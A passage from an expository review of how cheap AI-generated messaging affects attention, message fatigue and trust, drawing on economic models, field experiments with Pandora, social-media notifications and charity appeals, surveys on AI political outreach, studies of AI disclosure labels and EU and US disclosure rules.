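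Van Zandt (2004), in *Information Overload in a Network of Targeted Communication*, reaches a similar result without repeated messages. The model has many receivers, each worth more to some senders than to others. If communication is already cheap, a tax on messages benefits every sender, provided that the senders either get the revenue back as fixed payments or know enough about who is interested in what. Van Zandt (2001), an earlier version, also finds that a higher cost benefits most receivers, but not all.

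To see why knowledge matters, imagine a florist and a garage that can each write to a gardener and a driver. Each person reads only one message. The florist earns $10 if the gardener reads its message and $1 if the driver does, and the garage earns the reverse. When sending is free, both businesses write to both people, and each makes $5.50 on average. If a message costs $1, writing to the wrong person loses money, so each business writes only to its own customer, who is certain to read the message, and makes $9. But if the businesses can't tell the gardener from the driver, they keep writing to both and make only $3.50 each on average.

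AI should make it easier for senders to tell recipients apart, as it did in the German phishing experiment. But a sender who pays nothing per message has little reason to leave anyone out, however good its information about them. *Targeted information and limited attention* presents a model in which limited attention explains why firms target their messages less accurately than they could.

Political texting looks more like the shouting model than the one-message model, because campaigns text the same voters repeatedly. Campaigns are therefore more likely to share an interest in restraint than, say, thousands of businesses that each email a stranger once.

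### Readers who sort their mail

So far the receiver has opened messages at random, but most people look at the sender's name or the subject line first. Anderson and de Palma allow for this by letting her throw out what obviously doesn't interest her and keep a "Maybe" pile, which she then opens at random. Their main results still hold, because the pile itself can be too big. They assume that every message has the same chance of getting into the pile, whoever sent it.

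If the receiver in the first example could pick out the best messages without effort, she would read the top 29% when sending is free. Her surplus would be 0.143, nearly three times the 0.05 in the table, and the senders would make a total of 0.245, up from 0.10. The unread messages would do no harm. So the damage comes from her inability to tell messages apart as much as from their number. This is a best case, because real filters make mistakes and senders try to fool them.

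The example also assumes that the messages that earn senders the most are the most useful to her. Anderson and de Palma consider the opposite case, where one class of senders earns more per reading but offers her less. Every message has the same chance of being read, so these senders can keep writing after the others have stopped. Bad messages then drive out good ones, which the paper calls "Gresham's law of junk mail". If the bad messages aren't worth opening at all, she opens nothing and the channel falls out of use.

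In such a channel, a higher cost can make things worse because it removes the less profitable senders first. In one of the paper's examples, the more profitable half of the senders are useless to the receiver and the other half are useful. If sending costs more than an eighth of what the most profitable sender could earn from having a message read, nobody sends and nobody reads. Below that cost, the channel works because enough useful senders can afford to write. Making messages free to write could therefore help by letting in a local charity or a small club that never had money for a copywriter.

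### Recent models of AI supply

Several newer papers apply these ideas to AI directly, and they vary in how much of the conclusion they assume.

Catovic (2026), in *The Economics of Builder Saturation in Digital Markets*, looks at software products that compete for a fixed amount of attention, *A*. Each unit of attention earns a producer *p*, making a product costs *k*, and *z* measures the pull of everything else people could be doing. Producers enter until the last one makes no profit, so their number is

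B = pA / k − z

Suppose people have 1,000 hours of attention, each hour earns a producer $1, and *z* is 10. If a product costs $10 to make, 90 producers get ten hours each. If AI cuts the cost to $1, the number of producers rises to 990 and each gets one hour. Producers make no profit in either case.

The dilution of attention is a result of Catovic's model, but the zero profit is built into its assumptions that producers are identical and more can always enter. In Anderson and de Palma's model, senders differ, so the better ones still make money when the least profitable only breaks even. Catovic's formula has people spend more time on products as the number of products grows (990 hours instead of 900), whereas Anderson and de Palma's receiver gives messages less attention when their average quality falls.

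In *The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI*, Zhang and Zhang (2025) conclude that cheaper AI makes society worse off. They assume that AI can replace skilled people in making low-quality content but can only assist them with high-quality content. Cheaper AI then cuts the cost of bad content more than the cost of good content, and the bad content harms consumers and erodes trust. The result depends mostly on the initial assumption, which looks weaker now that AI has out-argued champion debaters, although persuasive text isn't always accurate.

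In their later paper, *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) assume that volume does harm. They subtract a penalty from every consumer's satisfaction that grows with the amount of AI content. In one simulation, AI more than triples total welfare. With a stronger penalty, welfare rises and then falls as AI content spreads. The paper's parameter list describes the penalty's strength as "calibrated to produce Inverted-U welfare", so the simulation can't be evidence that welfare will follow that path. In Anderson and de Palma's model, by contrast, the receiver's loss results from her own choices and the senders'.

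### Rival persuaders

Both of Anderson and de Palma's models treat messages as separate offers, so reading one doesn't change what another is worth. This assumption doesn't fit credit card companies well. They sent American households just over six billion offers in 2005, and they compete for the same sale as well as for attention. Anderson and de Palma call this a double common property problem, and think the case for expensive postage is strongest there. The assumption fits election campaigns even less well, because one side wants to undo the effect of the other's message.

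Kunievsky (2025), in *Polarization by Design*, asks what political elites would do with cheap persuasion. In the model, an elite needs majority support to carry out a policy, can pay to shift public opinion, and doesn't know which policy it will want next. Kunievsky proves that a single elite never gains by moving opinion away from an even split, because a divided public is the cheapest to tip either way. Cheaper persuasion moves opinion toward that split faster. The proof assumes that policies need a majority and that shifting many people costs disproportionately more than shifting a few. "Polarization" here means only that the public is close to evenly divided, whether or not the two halves dislike each other.

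If two opposed elites take turns in power, an even split is also easy for the rival to tip, so the one in power may prefer to build a majority that would cost the rival too much to overturn. Suppose that getting its way once is worth 1 to the rival, and that shifting a share *x* of the public costs *k* × *x*², the form Kunievsky uses in simulations. The rival will then pay for a shift of up to √(1/*k*). If *k* is 100, that is ten percentage points, so a majority of 60% is safe. A safe majority rises to about 82% if *k* is 10 and to 100% if *k* is 4. If *k* is below 4, no majority is safe. This fits Kunievsky's simulations of a long rivalry, in which opinion can stay locked on one side when persuasion is expensive but heads for an even split when it is cheap. Kunievsky solved the long rivalry numerically for particular values, so that result is less general than the one for a single elite.

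The model puts no limit on attention. Opinion moves whenever the elite in power pays, and the elite out of power can't act until its turn in power, so the two never compete for attention. But the covert chatbot experiment found that getting people to take in a message at all can be the hard part. If so, AI may have cut the cost of writing propaganda much more than the cost of changing public opinion, which is the only one of the two costs in the model.

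In other models, a reader often learns more from two opposed senders than from one. In *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (2026), a single biased source may give the same report in many different situations, so the reader can't tell which situation she is in. With two sources that exaggerate in opposite directions, she can rule out any situation in which one of them would have had to lie against its own interest. The result covers two sources, and more would need a separate analysis. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) cites related work in which competition can force senders to reveal everything they know.

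A weak rival may not help the receiver at all. In *Timely Persuasion with Opposing Senders* (2026), where two senders have limited budgets, competition benefits the receiver only once the rival's budget passes a critical level. In one case the paper plots, the rival needs as big a budget as the first sender. Cheap AI could help a poorly funded campaign reach that level if the cost of writing was what held it back. If the money goes on delivery, as it does with texts and television, the better-funded side keeps most of its advantage.

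A reader also has to take in both sides before comparing them. Persson (2013), in *Attention Manipulation and Information Overload*, shows that when attention is limited, competing suppliers of information can overload people and leave them knowing less. Even a sender with no competitors may overload people on purpose, for instance to hide an awkward fact among a hundred harmless ones.

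## What more messages do to response

In Anderson and de Palma's model, receivers read less when the average message gets worse. Measuring how much less, and how soon, takes experiments, because ordinary records can be misleading. For example, charities write most often to their best donors, so the people who get the most letters also give the most, and it can look as though nobody tires of being asked. The best studies randomized who got more messages.

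### Twenty-one months of advertisements

*Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on almost 35 million listeners of Pandora, a free, ad-supported American internet radio service. From June 2014 to April 2016, Pandora gave nine groups, each containing 1% of its listeners, a different combination of ad breaks per hour (three, four or six) and ads per break (one, two, or alternating between one and two). A control group of 10% got the usual schedule. Advertisers didn't fill every slot, and the experiment covered only the mobile apps, so the actual averages ranged from 2.7 ads an hour in the lightest group to 5.0 in the heaviest, compared with 3.6 in the control group.

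Each additional ad per hour cut listening time in the final month by 2.1%. The group with the most ads listened 2.9% less than the control group, the group with the fewest listened 1.8% more, and the others fell close to a straight line between them. It made little difference whether the ads came in many short breaks or a few long ones.

Most of the loss came from people not tuning in. About 40% came from listeners who stopped using Pandora altogether, and 42% came from the rest listening on fewer days. Only 18% came from people listening for less time on the days they tuned in. Goli and colleagues suggest that something else, such as the length of a commute, often determines how long people listen once they have started.

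Each extra ad per hour raised the share of listeners paying $4.99 a month for an ad-free subscription by 0.14 percentage points, and the share who had stopped listening by 0.34 points. Listeners over 55 were twice as likely as those under 25 to respond by subscribing, while the younger listeners were more likely to stop listening.

A 2.1% loss is small given that one more ad per hour is a 28% increase in advertising. Even after some people had left, the audience heard roughly 25% more ads in total. If the linear trend continued, that total would keep growing until about 26 ads an hour. That is too far beyond the data to trust, but Pandora was clearly far from the point where adding ads means people hear fewer of them. People can hear an ad without responding to it, though, and the researchers didn't measure sales. They cite work on search advertising in which people who saw more ads gradually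 became less likely to click on any of them.

The reaction also built slowly, growing for 12 to 15 months before levelling off. After a month or two it was only about a third of its eventual size. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* describes a second Pandora experiment, with more than seven million users over 18 months. The effect on listening again took more than a year to level off, while the effect on subscriptions took less than six months.

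Goli and colleagues also estimated the loss per extra ad without using the experiment, by applying standard statistical methods to the control group alone. They got between 3.5% and 11.5%, instead of the experiment's 2.1%. One likely reason is that advertisers limit how often the same person hears their ad. People who listen all day use up the ads meant for them, so heavy listening leads to a lighter ad load. This makes it look as though the lighter load caused the listening. A campaign strategist who says texts stopped working because everyone overused them may be right, but has weaker evidence than these mistaken estimates were based on.

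### Notifications

Phone notifications resemble campaign texts more than radio ads do, because they interrupt people and anyone can switch them off. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a review based on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, describes an experiment lasting more than a year in which Facebook sent some users only the notifications that seemed relevant to them. At first these users spent less time on Facebook than the control group, but after a year they spent more.

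The Facebook result deserves less weight than Pandora's because the review gives neither the number of users nor the size of the effect. Facebook also changed two things at once, since removing irrelevant notifications reduces the number sent and raises their average quality. Still, the result would be expected if people decide whether to look at a notification based on the last few they received.

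*Should I send this notification?* (O'Brien, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a 33-day experiment in which Twitter tried several notification policies on different groups of users. Twitter's usual system withheld notifications that a user seemed unlikely to open, and capped the number per day. The researchers switched the filter off for some users and also raised the cap for some of those. Other users got a new system that tried to predict how each notification would affect their response to later ones. All the changes below are relative to the usual system, and the column for total opens is calculated from the two before it.

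| Policy | Notifications sent | Share opened | Total opened | Daily users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | +17% | −12% | +3% | +0.4% |
| No filter, cap raised by two | +25% | −16% | +6% | +0.5% |
| New system, milder version | −6% | +8% | +2% | +0.2% |
| New system, stricter version | −13% | +14% | about 0 | −0.3% |

When Twitter sent every notification, slightly more people used it each day, and the number who allowed its notifications did not change significantly. This is evidence against the simplest idea of fatigue, in which every extra message does harm, although the experiment lasted 33 days, which is short compared with Pandora's.

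Fatigue isn't the only possible explanation for the fall in the share opened. The extra notifications were the ones the filter had picked out as dull, so people would have opened fewer of them even if they weren't tired of notifications. A falling response rate alone isn't enough to tell whether people are tired or the sender has started sending worse messages.

O'Brien and colleagues looked for fatigue in past data and found that people who had just ignored several notifications in a row were less likely to open the next one. But somebody who ignores notifications all week and opens them at the weekend would produce the same pattern without ever getting tired. The researchers therefore had to guess how much of the pattern was real, and tried several guesses. The milder version in the table assumed 20% and did best overall. The stricter one assumed 40%. (The versions also had different daily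 caps, so this isn't a measurement of fatigue.)

Senders can sometimes send fewer messages without reducing response if they choose them better. Meta (2022) reports that Instagram sent substantially fewer notifications, with no decline in use, once it selected them by how much each was likely to increase use. The older method favoured the notifications people were most likely to tap, even if those people would have opened Instagram anyway.

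Timing may also affect response. Jeunen and Wheeler (2025), in *Behavioural Effects of Agentic Messaging*, studied 6.4 million users of a tax-filing app over two months. Half got messages on the company's usual schedules, and for the other half AI agents chose the moment, the channel and the wording. The agents' messages led to 21% fewer unsubscriptions, and Jeunen and Wheeler say the volume of messages stayed stable.

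If so, a sender can reduce fatigue without sending less. But the two researchers work for the company that makes the system, and in their discussion they credit it with "fewer total interventions", which is hard to reconcile with a stable volume. They also compared unsubscriptions by which system had sent the message, rather than simply by the user's group, so the comparison is less reliable than the random assignment suggests.

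### Charity appeals

Experiments with charities can measure the cost of fatigue in money, because the researchers see the donations. For *The hidden costs of nudging*, Damgaard and Gravert (2016) worked with DanChurchAid, one of Denmark's largest charities. In 2013 the charity emailed 17,391 past donors to ask for a gift within ten days. Half of them were to get a reminder a week later if they had neither given nor unsubscribed.

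The reminder raised the share of people who gave from 0.35% to 0.53% and the share who unsubscribed from 2.1% to 3.7%. That is 16 more donors and 132 more unsubscribers, or about eight subscribers lost for every donor gained. The rise in unsubscribing is far too big to be due to chance. The rise in giving is less certain, since chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in fifteen.

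Whether the reminder was worth sending depends on what the lost subscribers would have given later. Damgaard and Gravert estimate that unsubscribing reduced a person's giving by 0.62 Danish kroner a month, or about 11 US cents, though the estimate is so noisy that the true figure could be zero. They applied this estimate to one of the charity's regular monthly emails, which raised 1.38 kroner per recipient. If the charity discounts future income at 10% a year, the lost donations come to 0.38 kroner and the email is clearly worth sending. At 2%, they come to 1.13 kroner, most of what the email raised.

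The 2013 reminder does worse on the same figure. It raised an extra 0.42 kroner per person and drove away an extra 1.5% of the list, so the lost donations would cancel the gain in a little under four years. The inputs are so uncertain that the reminder could easily have been a good idea or a bad one.

Damgaard and Gravert also estimate that each email is as annoying to the recipient as losing 13 kroner ($2.35), or about three minutes of average Danish pay. That seems too high for an average, since most people can delete an email in seconds. They infer the figure from the 0.5% of people who unsubscribed after a typical email, and they assume that everyone finds the emails equally annoying, but the people who unsubscribe are probably the most annoyed.

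In a second experiment in 2015, DanChurchAid emailed about 43,600 past donors. It told one group to expect an email roughly once a month and promised another only one in the next three months. Over the following three days, 0.49% of the first group and 0.30% of the second unsubscribed, and giving did not differ between the groups. So people unsubscribe partly because of the messages they expect to receive.

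But the promise may only have delayed some of the unsubscribing. When the charity emailed everybody again a month later, 90 people in the group that got the promise unsubscribed, compared with 70 in the other group. Over the two emails, the totals were nearly the same, at 134 and 141.

Some people would have left however few messages they received. When asked why, several wrote comments like "I give when I can, but not when you ask".

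*Do Charities Get More when They Ask More Often?* (Donkers, van Diepen and Franses, 2010) describes the clearest case of more requests raising more money. Five large charities in the Netherlands combined their donor lists and sent 17,094 extra letters in one week of March 2007. Past donors were randomly assigned to get no extra letter, one, or several, with at most one from each charity. The researchers then tracked everyone's donations for five months.

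An extra letter brought in €1.81 straight away and reduced later donations by €1.21. The researchers put the overall gain at €0.69, although these two figures imply €0.60. Sending a letter and handling the payment cost about €0.51, which left the charities with at most €0.18 per letter. If they had counted only the immediate response, they would have put their gain at €1.30.

People who gave in March may have felt they had done their share for the spring, even if they liked the letter, so the later loss isn't necessarily due to fatigue. The charity loses the same amount either way, but a gentler tone, which might help with fatigue, would do nothing for a donor who has already given all they budgeted.

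### Why short tests favour sending more

The gain from an extra message comes almost at once. Nearly all of DanChurchAid's donations arrived on the day of an email or the day after. The losses build up over months, as people stop looking at messages or leave, and most senders stop measuring long before then. According to Sigerson and colleagues, a typical experiment on an online platform lasts between three days and three months.

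Experts at a workshop said that when what people see on social media changes, the effect on daily use takes about a month to reach half its final size. If the gap to that final size shrinks by the same percentage each day, a one-week test would measure about 15% of the final effect and a two-week test about 28%.

An invented example shows how badly this can mislead. Suppose a shop emails 100,000 subscribers once a week and earns $1,000 each time. Nobody new joins the list, and nobody leaves it as long as the shop sends only one email a week. A second weekly email would bring in another $600, but would also make 0.5% of the remaining subscribers leave every week, about the share that DanChurchAid lost because of a single email in 2015.

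In a four-week test, sending a second weekly email raises revenue by 59%. But the extra email also shrinks the list, and after a little under two years the shop earns less each week than it would have from one email to the full list. After about four years, it has earned less in total. A shop that expects to be around in ten years should probably not send the second email, while a campaign that shuts down on election night probably should, although this leaves a smaller list for whoever uses it next.

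Software makes the same mistake if its designers reward it only for immediate responses. O'Brien and colleagues point out that such a system will always send the notification, because the user might open it and the system gets no reward for holding it back.

Longer-term targets can also go wrong. One workshop participant described a company that noticed people who are active after a week tend to be active after two months, and then sent everybody a notification every seven days. The notifications raise first-week activity, but they may also make it a worse predictor of activity at two months.

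Short tests still seem to get the direction of an effect right most of the time. Sigerson and colleagues report broad agreement that an effect rarely changes direction over time, even when its size changes a lot. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. Pinterest found that badges, the small marks on an app's icon that show something new is waiting, raised daily use by 7% at first and still raised it by 2.5% later.

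That record may make short tests look slightly more reliable than they are. Two months isn't long, given that Pandora's listeners were still adjusting after a year. Companies also tend to stop experiments early when they go badly, so long-running ones aren't typical.

The reversals that do happen often involve changes in quality. Facebook removed some of its protections against clickbait and other poor content for a random group of users. These users were more active than others after a month but less active after two years. YouTube did the opposite, pushing trashy videos down its rankings. People watched 0.5% less after three weeks, but more than a comparison group by three months. Facebook's notification experiment is another example. A sender should therefore worry most about extra messages that are worse than the ones people already get, and a short test is least likely to catch the harm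 from those messages.

Tests on an existing mailing list also miss the people who have already unsubscribed. In DanChurchAid's first experiment 2.9% of people unsubscribed, and two years later only 0.4% did. Damgaard and Gravert think that people who dislike such emails may have left by then. A sender who runs tests on an old list is measuring the tolerance of the most patient part of the public.

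### One sender or the whole channel

People can tire of a single sender and unsubscribe from one charity or mute one app. They can also tire of a whole channel and stop reading texts or emails from anyone they don't know. A sender bears most of the loss when people tire of it alone, so it has a reason to measure that fatigue and send fewer messages. Fatigue with a channel is an externality, because every sender who uses the channel shares the loss.

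Donkers and colleagues could tell the two apart because they studied five charities and controlled how many letters each donor got. An extra letter from one charity cut that charity's income over the next five months by about €1.51 per person. Other charities' later income didn't fall and, if anything, rose slightly.

The charities did compete within the week. A letter from a rival lowered the expected gift by about 4%, from €2.41 to €2.31, because fewer people responded and those who did gave less. This was congestion more than fatigue, and the effect had disappeared by the next mailing. Donkers and colleagues conclude that charities hardly need to coordinate, except perhaps by taking turns and being careful before Christmas.

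However, Dutch households typically got fewer than two charity letters a week, and even people who gave to all five charities heard from one of them only about once a fortnight. An American voter who gets five political texts a day receives messages far more often.

Pandora's experiment raised the number of ads from all advertisers together, so it measures fatigue with the platform and can't show whether people tired of any particular advertiser. The Facebook, Twitter and DanChurchAid experiments each changed what one sender did. If some Twitter users got so fed up that they silenced every app on their phones, Twitter's experiment would measure the loss to Twitter but not the loss to the other apps.

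None of these experiments can measure how much response has already fallen in a channel that is full. If everyone has grown tired of texts, the people who get an extra one and the people who don't are equally tired, so comparing them shows only the effect of one more text. That effect may be very small even if the total has greatly reduced response. Measuring the effect of the total would mean protecting a random group of people from most senders for a few months, then sending them and everyone else the same message and comparing the responses. A phone carrier could do this, but a single campaign can't block other senders' texts.

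### What people say they avoid

Murmuration's *Campaign Communication and Civic Engagement* (2026) reports a survey of 4,650 Americans that Murmuration and its partner Civic Shout conducted after the November midterms. In the months before the election, 54% had received political emails or texts at least daily, and 44% had received several a day. Thirty-seven percent said a message had made them feel less positive about a candidate or organisation they otherwise supported, and this share was almost the same among Democrats, Republicans and independents.

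Forty-two percent had avoided donating, signing a petition or getting involved with a political organisation because they didn't want more emails or texts, and 71% said they would join a national "Do Not Contact" list for political messages.

The 42% is good evidence that this happens, but not of how much campaigns lose as a result. It combines three different actions, and counts somebody who once skipped a petition the same as somebody who gave up donating. It also relies on people knowing why they didn't do something, and "I didn't want the texts" is a more comfortable reason for not donating than "I didn't want to give". Saying yes to a do-not-contact list in a survey takes less effort than joining one. Both sponsors also benefit if campaigns rethink how they reach people, since Murmuration offers organising tools to community groups and Civic Shout runs a petition platform that organisations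 use to find supporters.

A survey and a field experiment on Dutch charity letters produced different results on whether irritation reduces donations. Van Diepen, Donkers and Franses surveyed 213 people for *Irritation Due to Direct Mailings from Charities* (2006) and found that too many letters irritated them and that the irritation reduced their yearly donations. The same researchers then ran a field experiment with five of the country's largest charities, reported in *Does Irritation Induced by Charitable Direct Mailings Reduce Donations?* (2009). The letters irritated people, but the irritation affected neither what they said about their giving nor what they gave.

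The Murmuration survey, however, includes people whom the charity experiments had to leave out. Everyone in the Danish and Dutch experiments was already on a list because they had given before. People who decide not to sign a petition because of the texts that would follow never join a list, so the organisation that wrote the petition has no record of them.

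## What AI-written messages do to trust

Apart from volume, people also turn away from messages because they believe a machine wrote them. Suppose an animal shelter emails an appeal and a reader decides that AI wrote it. She may doubt the message itself, such as its story about a dog that needs surgery. She may think less of the shelter, even the next time it writes. Or she may start to doubt appeals from every charity, including those whose staff write their own. The first two losses fall on the sender who used AI, but the third is an externality because it falls mostly on other senders, as does fatigue with a whole channel.

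People can lose trust in a sender who uses AI even when they still trust the message. *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes earlier research by Rae in which readers trusted the quality of a text equally whether or not it was labeled as written with AI. But they thought the writers who had used AI were less qualified and had made less effort.

### The persuasion penalty and the AI penalty

*The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom on their views of ways a campaign might contact them. Each person named a political issue that mattered to them, then read a description of outreach by a campaign on the other side of that issue. The study randomly varied whether they would talk to a human campaigner or an AI chatbot, and whether the aim was to inform them or to change their mind. About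 450 people in each country read each of the four versions.

The persuasion penalty is how much worse people rated outreach that aimed to change their minds, averaged over human and chatbot contact. The AI penalty is how much worse they rated chatbot contact than human contact, averaged over the two aims. The table gives both penalties in points on a seven-point scale. Differences in brackets are small enough to be due to chance.

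| | Persuasion, US | Persuasion, UK | AI, US | AI, UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest in taking part | (−0.18) | −0.23 | (+0.02) | (−0.03) |
| Feeling of threat to own freedom | +0.87 | +0.79 | +0.19 | +0.27 |
| Acceptability | −0.50 | −0.57 | −0.58 | −0.55 |
| Expected positive impact | −0.30 | −0.31 | −0.44 | −0.31 |
| Intention to avoid campaigns in future | +0.42 | +0.56 | +0.38 | +0.50 |
| Negative view of the organisation | +0.38 | +0.40 | +0.55 | +0.48 |

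The AI penalty on the organisation is about 0.4 standard deviations in both countries. People also intend more strongly to avoid campaigns in future, so other campaigns would bear part of the loss.

People seem to object to persuasion and to AI for different reasons. Persuasion mainly made them feel that someone was threatening their freedom to hold their own opinion, a feeling psychologists call reactance. AI had much less effect on reactance, but it did more than persuasion to make people agree that "this kind of outreach is not how campaigns should operate", though Jungherr and Rauchfleisch hadn't planned that comparison in advance.

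In the UK, the penalties for using a chatbot and for trying to persuade people partly overlapped. Compared with using a human to inform people, using a chatbot to inform them worsened their view of the organisation by 0.63 points, and using a human to persuade them worsened it by 0.55. Using a chatbot to persuade them worsened it by 0.88, less than the sum of 1.18. The overlap was significant for four of the six British outcomes and none of the American ones. The researchers had predicted that the penalties would compound, since a machine that sets out to change your mind might seem especially manipulative.

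All six American estimates leaned in the same direction as the British ones, and for the intention to avoid campaigns the overlap was nearly as large (0.27 against 0.35). Jungherr and Rauchfleisch may therefore be reading too much into the difference when they suggest that Americans are more used to persuasive campaigning, so they reject it less completely and have more room left to object to AI.

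Outreach that was both persuasive and AI-run got the worst ratings in both countries. But the penalties for persuasion and for using AI overlap, so a group that only wants to inform people, such as the publisher of a non-partisan voter guide, may lose more by switching to AI than a campaign that people already resent.

The chatbot made no difference to people's interest in taking part. Interest was already low, averaging 3.6 in the US and 3.8 in the UK, so there may have been little room for it to drop. If real voters react the same way, a campaign that counts only replies won't notice that switching to AI has made voters think worse of it. A less worrying reading is that people disapprove of AI outreach when surveyed but don't care enough to act on it.

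The experiment can't show which interpretation is right, because participants reacted to a description and never received a message. The description also disclosed the use of AI and the intent to persuade, which a real campaign might not do. The campaign always opposed the participants' position on an issue they cared about. Whether people mind AI as much when their own side uses it is unknown, though over a third of respondents in the Murmuration survey said a message had put them off someone they otherwise supported.

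The penalty was larger among people who saw AI as risky. In the UK, people who usually avoid political conversations were relatively more willing to talk to the chatbot, perhaps because arguing with a machine is less awkward than arguing with a person.

### Labels and the honest sender

Senders who admit to using AI can lose trust for being honest. In all 13 experiments that Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona reported in *The transparency dilemma*, people trusted someone who disclosed using AI less than someone who didn't. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, reports that students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisement disclosed AI use, and clients trusted a graphic designer who disclosed it 20% less.

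Disclosing AI use lowered trust even when the disclosure said that AI had only proofread the work or that a human had checked it. Trust fell whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. The drop was smaller among people with a favourable view of technology.

Trust fell most when somebody else revealed the AI use. Schilke and Reimann therefore think disclosure may be the better policy, but that depends on how likely exposure is. Suppose admitting AI use lowers people's trust in a sender by 18%, as in the advertising experiment, and exposure would lower it by 30%, an invented figure. The sender keeps more trust on average by not disclosing unless the chance of exposure is above 60%.

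People probably can't tell whether AI wrote most of the messages they receive. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 people tried to tell whether AI had written short self-descriptions. They were right 50% to 52% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. People who use AI for writing every day do much better, but most recipients of a charity appeal aren't in that group.

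When only some senders use labels, people also have reason to doubt the messages without one. Suppose AI writes half of all messages and a third of those messages carry a label. AI then wrote 40% of the unlabelled messages, and readers can't tell which. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers showed people Airbnb hosts' profiles, all written by humans, and said that AI had written some or all of them. Believing that AI had written a profile lowered trust in the host only when people thought the profiles were a mixture of human and AI writing.

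So a channel where everyone uses AI openly might lose less trust than one where only some people do. A rule that only honest senders follow would produce that mix. But Airbnb profiles are short and practical, and people might object to machine-written political appeals even if they knew every campaign sent them.

Labeling a message as AI-written should reduce trust most where people expected a human. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,610 people in which a plain notice that advice came from an AI system had no detectable effect on what people thought of the system or how far its advice swayed them. They were evaluating a chatbot, so the notice probably told them nothing new.

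The trust penalty for AI-written messages might shrink as AI writing becomes normal. Schilke and Reimann, in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), trace the penalty to impressions that the person is working in an unusual way, isn't committed to the job, and isn't being authentic. The first impression should fade as more people use AI. The other two may not, because a reader can know that everybody uses AI for condolence letters and still feel that the sender didn't bother.

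The amount of detail in a label may also matter. For *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), Prajod, Cools and colleagues had people read twelve short news articles that ChatGPT had edited or largely written. The first four had no label. On the other eight, one group saw a one-line label about AI, and the other saw a paragraph that explained what the AI had done, said that a human had reviewed the article, and gave an address for reporting errors. After every four articles, the researchers asked people whether they would subscribe to the fictional outlet behind them. Half said yes with no label, 44% with the single line, and 28% with the paragraph.

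That is weak evidence. The researchers recruited only 40 people, and just 18 of those they analysed saw the long label. Chance alone would produce a drop as large as the one from 50% to 28% about one time in 17. Everyone also read the unlabelled articles first, so boredom may explain part of the drop. On the questionnaire, the long label significantly reduced trust only in lifestyle articles. Yet when asked which label they preferred, 22 of 34 people chose the long one.

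The other six participants had to be left out because they missed or skipped a label, even though they were instructed to read it. People glancing at their email would presumably miss many more labels.

### What disclosure law requires

The European Union now requires some disclosure. Most of the duties in Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules* (2026). Developers of chatbots must make sure people know they are talking to a machine, unless that is obvious. Developers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a form that software can read. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) says that developers of systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply with this marking rule.

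Those two duties fall on developers. Organisations that use AI must disclose deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) and AI-written text they publish to inform people about matters of public interest. The law firm Reed Smith notes that nobody has to label deepfakes made before August. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation.

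The rule on text doesn't apply if a human has reviewed the text and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. A campaign whose staff approve an AI-written newsletter can probably send it without a visible label. A chatbot that answers voters' replies still has to identify itself as AI. The machine-readable mark is of little use to email readers unless their software checks for it.

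American rules come mostly from the states and are narrower. Since 2019, California has banned using a bot online to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. The law defines "online" as websites and apps, so it may not cover ordinary phone texts. By the end of 2025, more than half of the states had passed laws about AI in election material. Most of these laws deal with deepfakes of candidates, so they wouldn't require a label on a truthful fundraising text that AI wrote.

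### Suspicion without labels

Book reviews on Amazon show how readers react when no reliable label tells them whether AI wrote a book. In early 2026, Dibia collected 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 bestsellers in eight categories. An AI model scored each review for how strongly the reviewer suspected that AI had written the book, and a second model checked a fifth of the scores and almost always confirmed them.

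Reviewers suspected AI writing in only 4.4% of the reviews. The figure was 35% for books about generative AI (13 of 37 reviews), and the next highest was 5.7%, for gardening books. Some reviewers had good evidence, such as ChatGPT's replies pasted into the text or an author who didn't seem to exist. Others used "AI-generated" as a general insult for shallow or formulaic writing.

The insult matters for trust in the channel because readers can direct it at people who wrote every word themselves. Dibia couldn't establish which books AI had really written, so the reviews don't show how often readers wrongly accuse human authors. They also overstate how common suspicion is among readers, because Dibia used critical reviews that other customers had voted helpful and included extra one-star reviews. Even in this sample, suspicion was rare outside books about AI. But an average rating can hide suspicion.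 The book that drew the most had 4.1 stars, though half of its critical reviews mentioned AI.

AI can make readers trust a writer more when they don't suspect it was used. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs about political questions. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then produced another version from the writer's rating of the proposal, bullet points or full paragraph, which the writer could edit. Writers edited the AI version only 23% of the time and preferred it to their own 63% of the time.

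About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without being told anything about AI. On scales from 0 to 100, they rated the AI versions 23 points more informative and 9.5 points clearer, and the writers of those versions 8 points more confident. They also thought the writers were better educated and richer. But they rated the writers' politics 4.5 points more extreme, which most of the writers said they wouldn't want.

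The researchers then measured trust by letting each of 802 readers give any part of 20 pence to a paragraph's author. The author would receive three times that amount and could choose how much to return. Readers gave an average of 1.56 pence more to authors who had used AI. The difference was 2.49 pence when AI had greatly changed the impression of the writer, and 0.58 pence when it had changed that impression little. In a separate test with 7,996 readers, the AI versions moved opinion 1.4 points further than the human ones.

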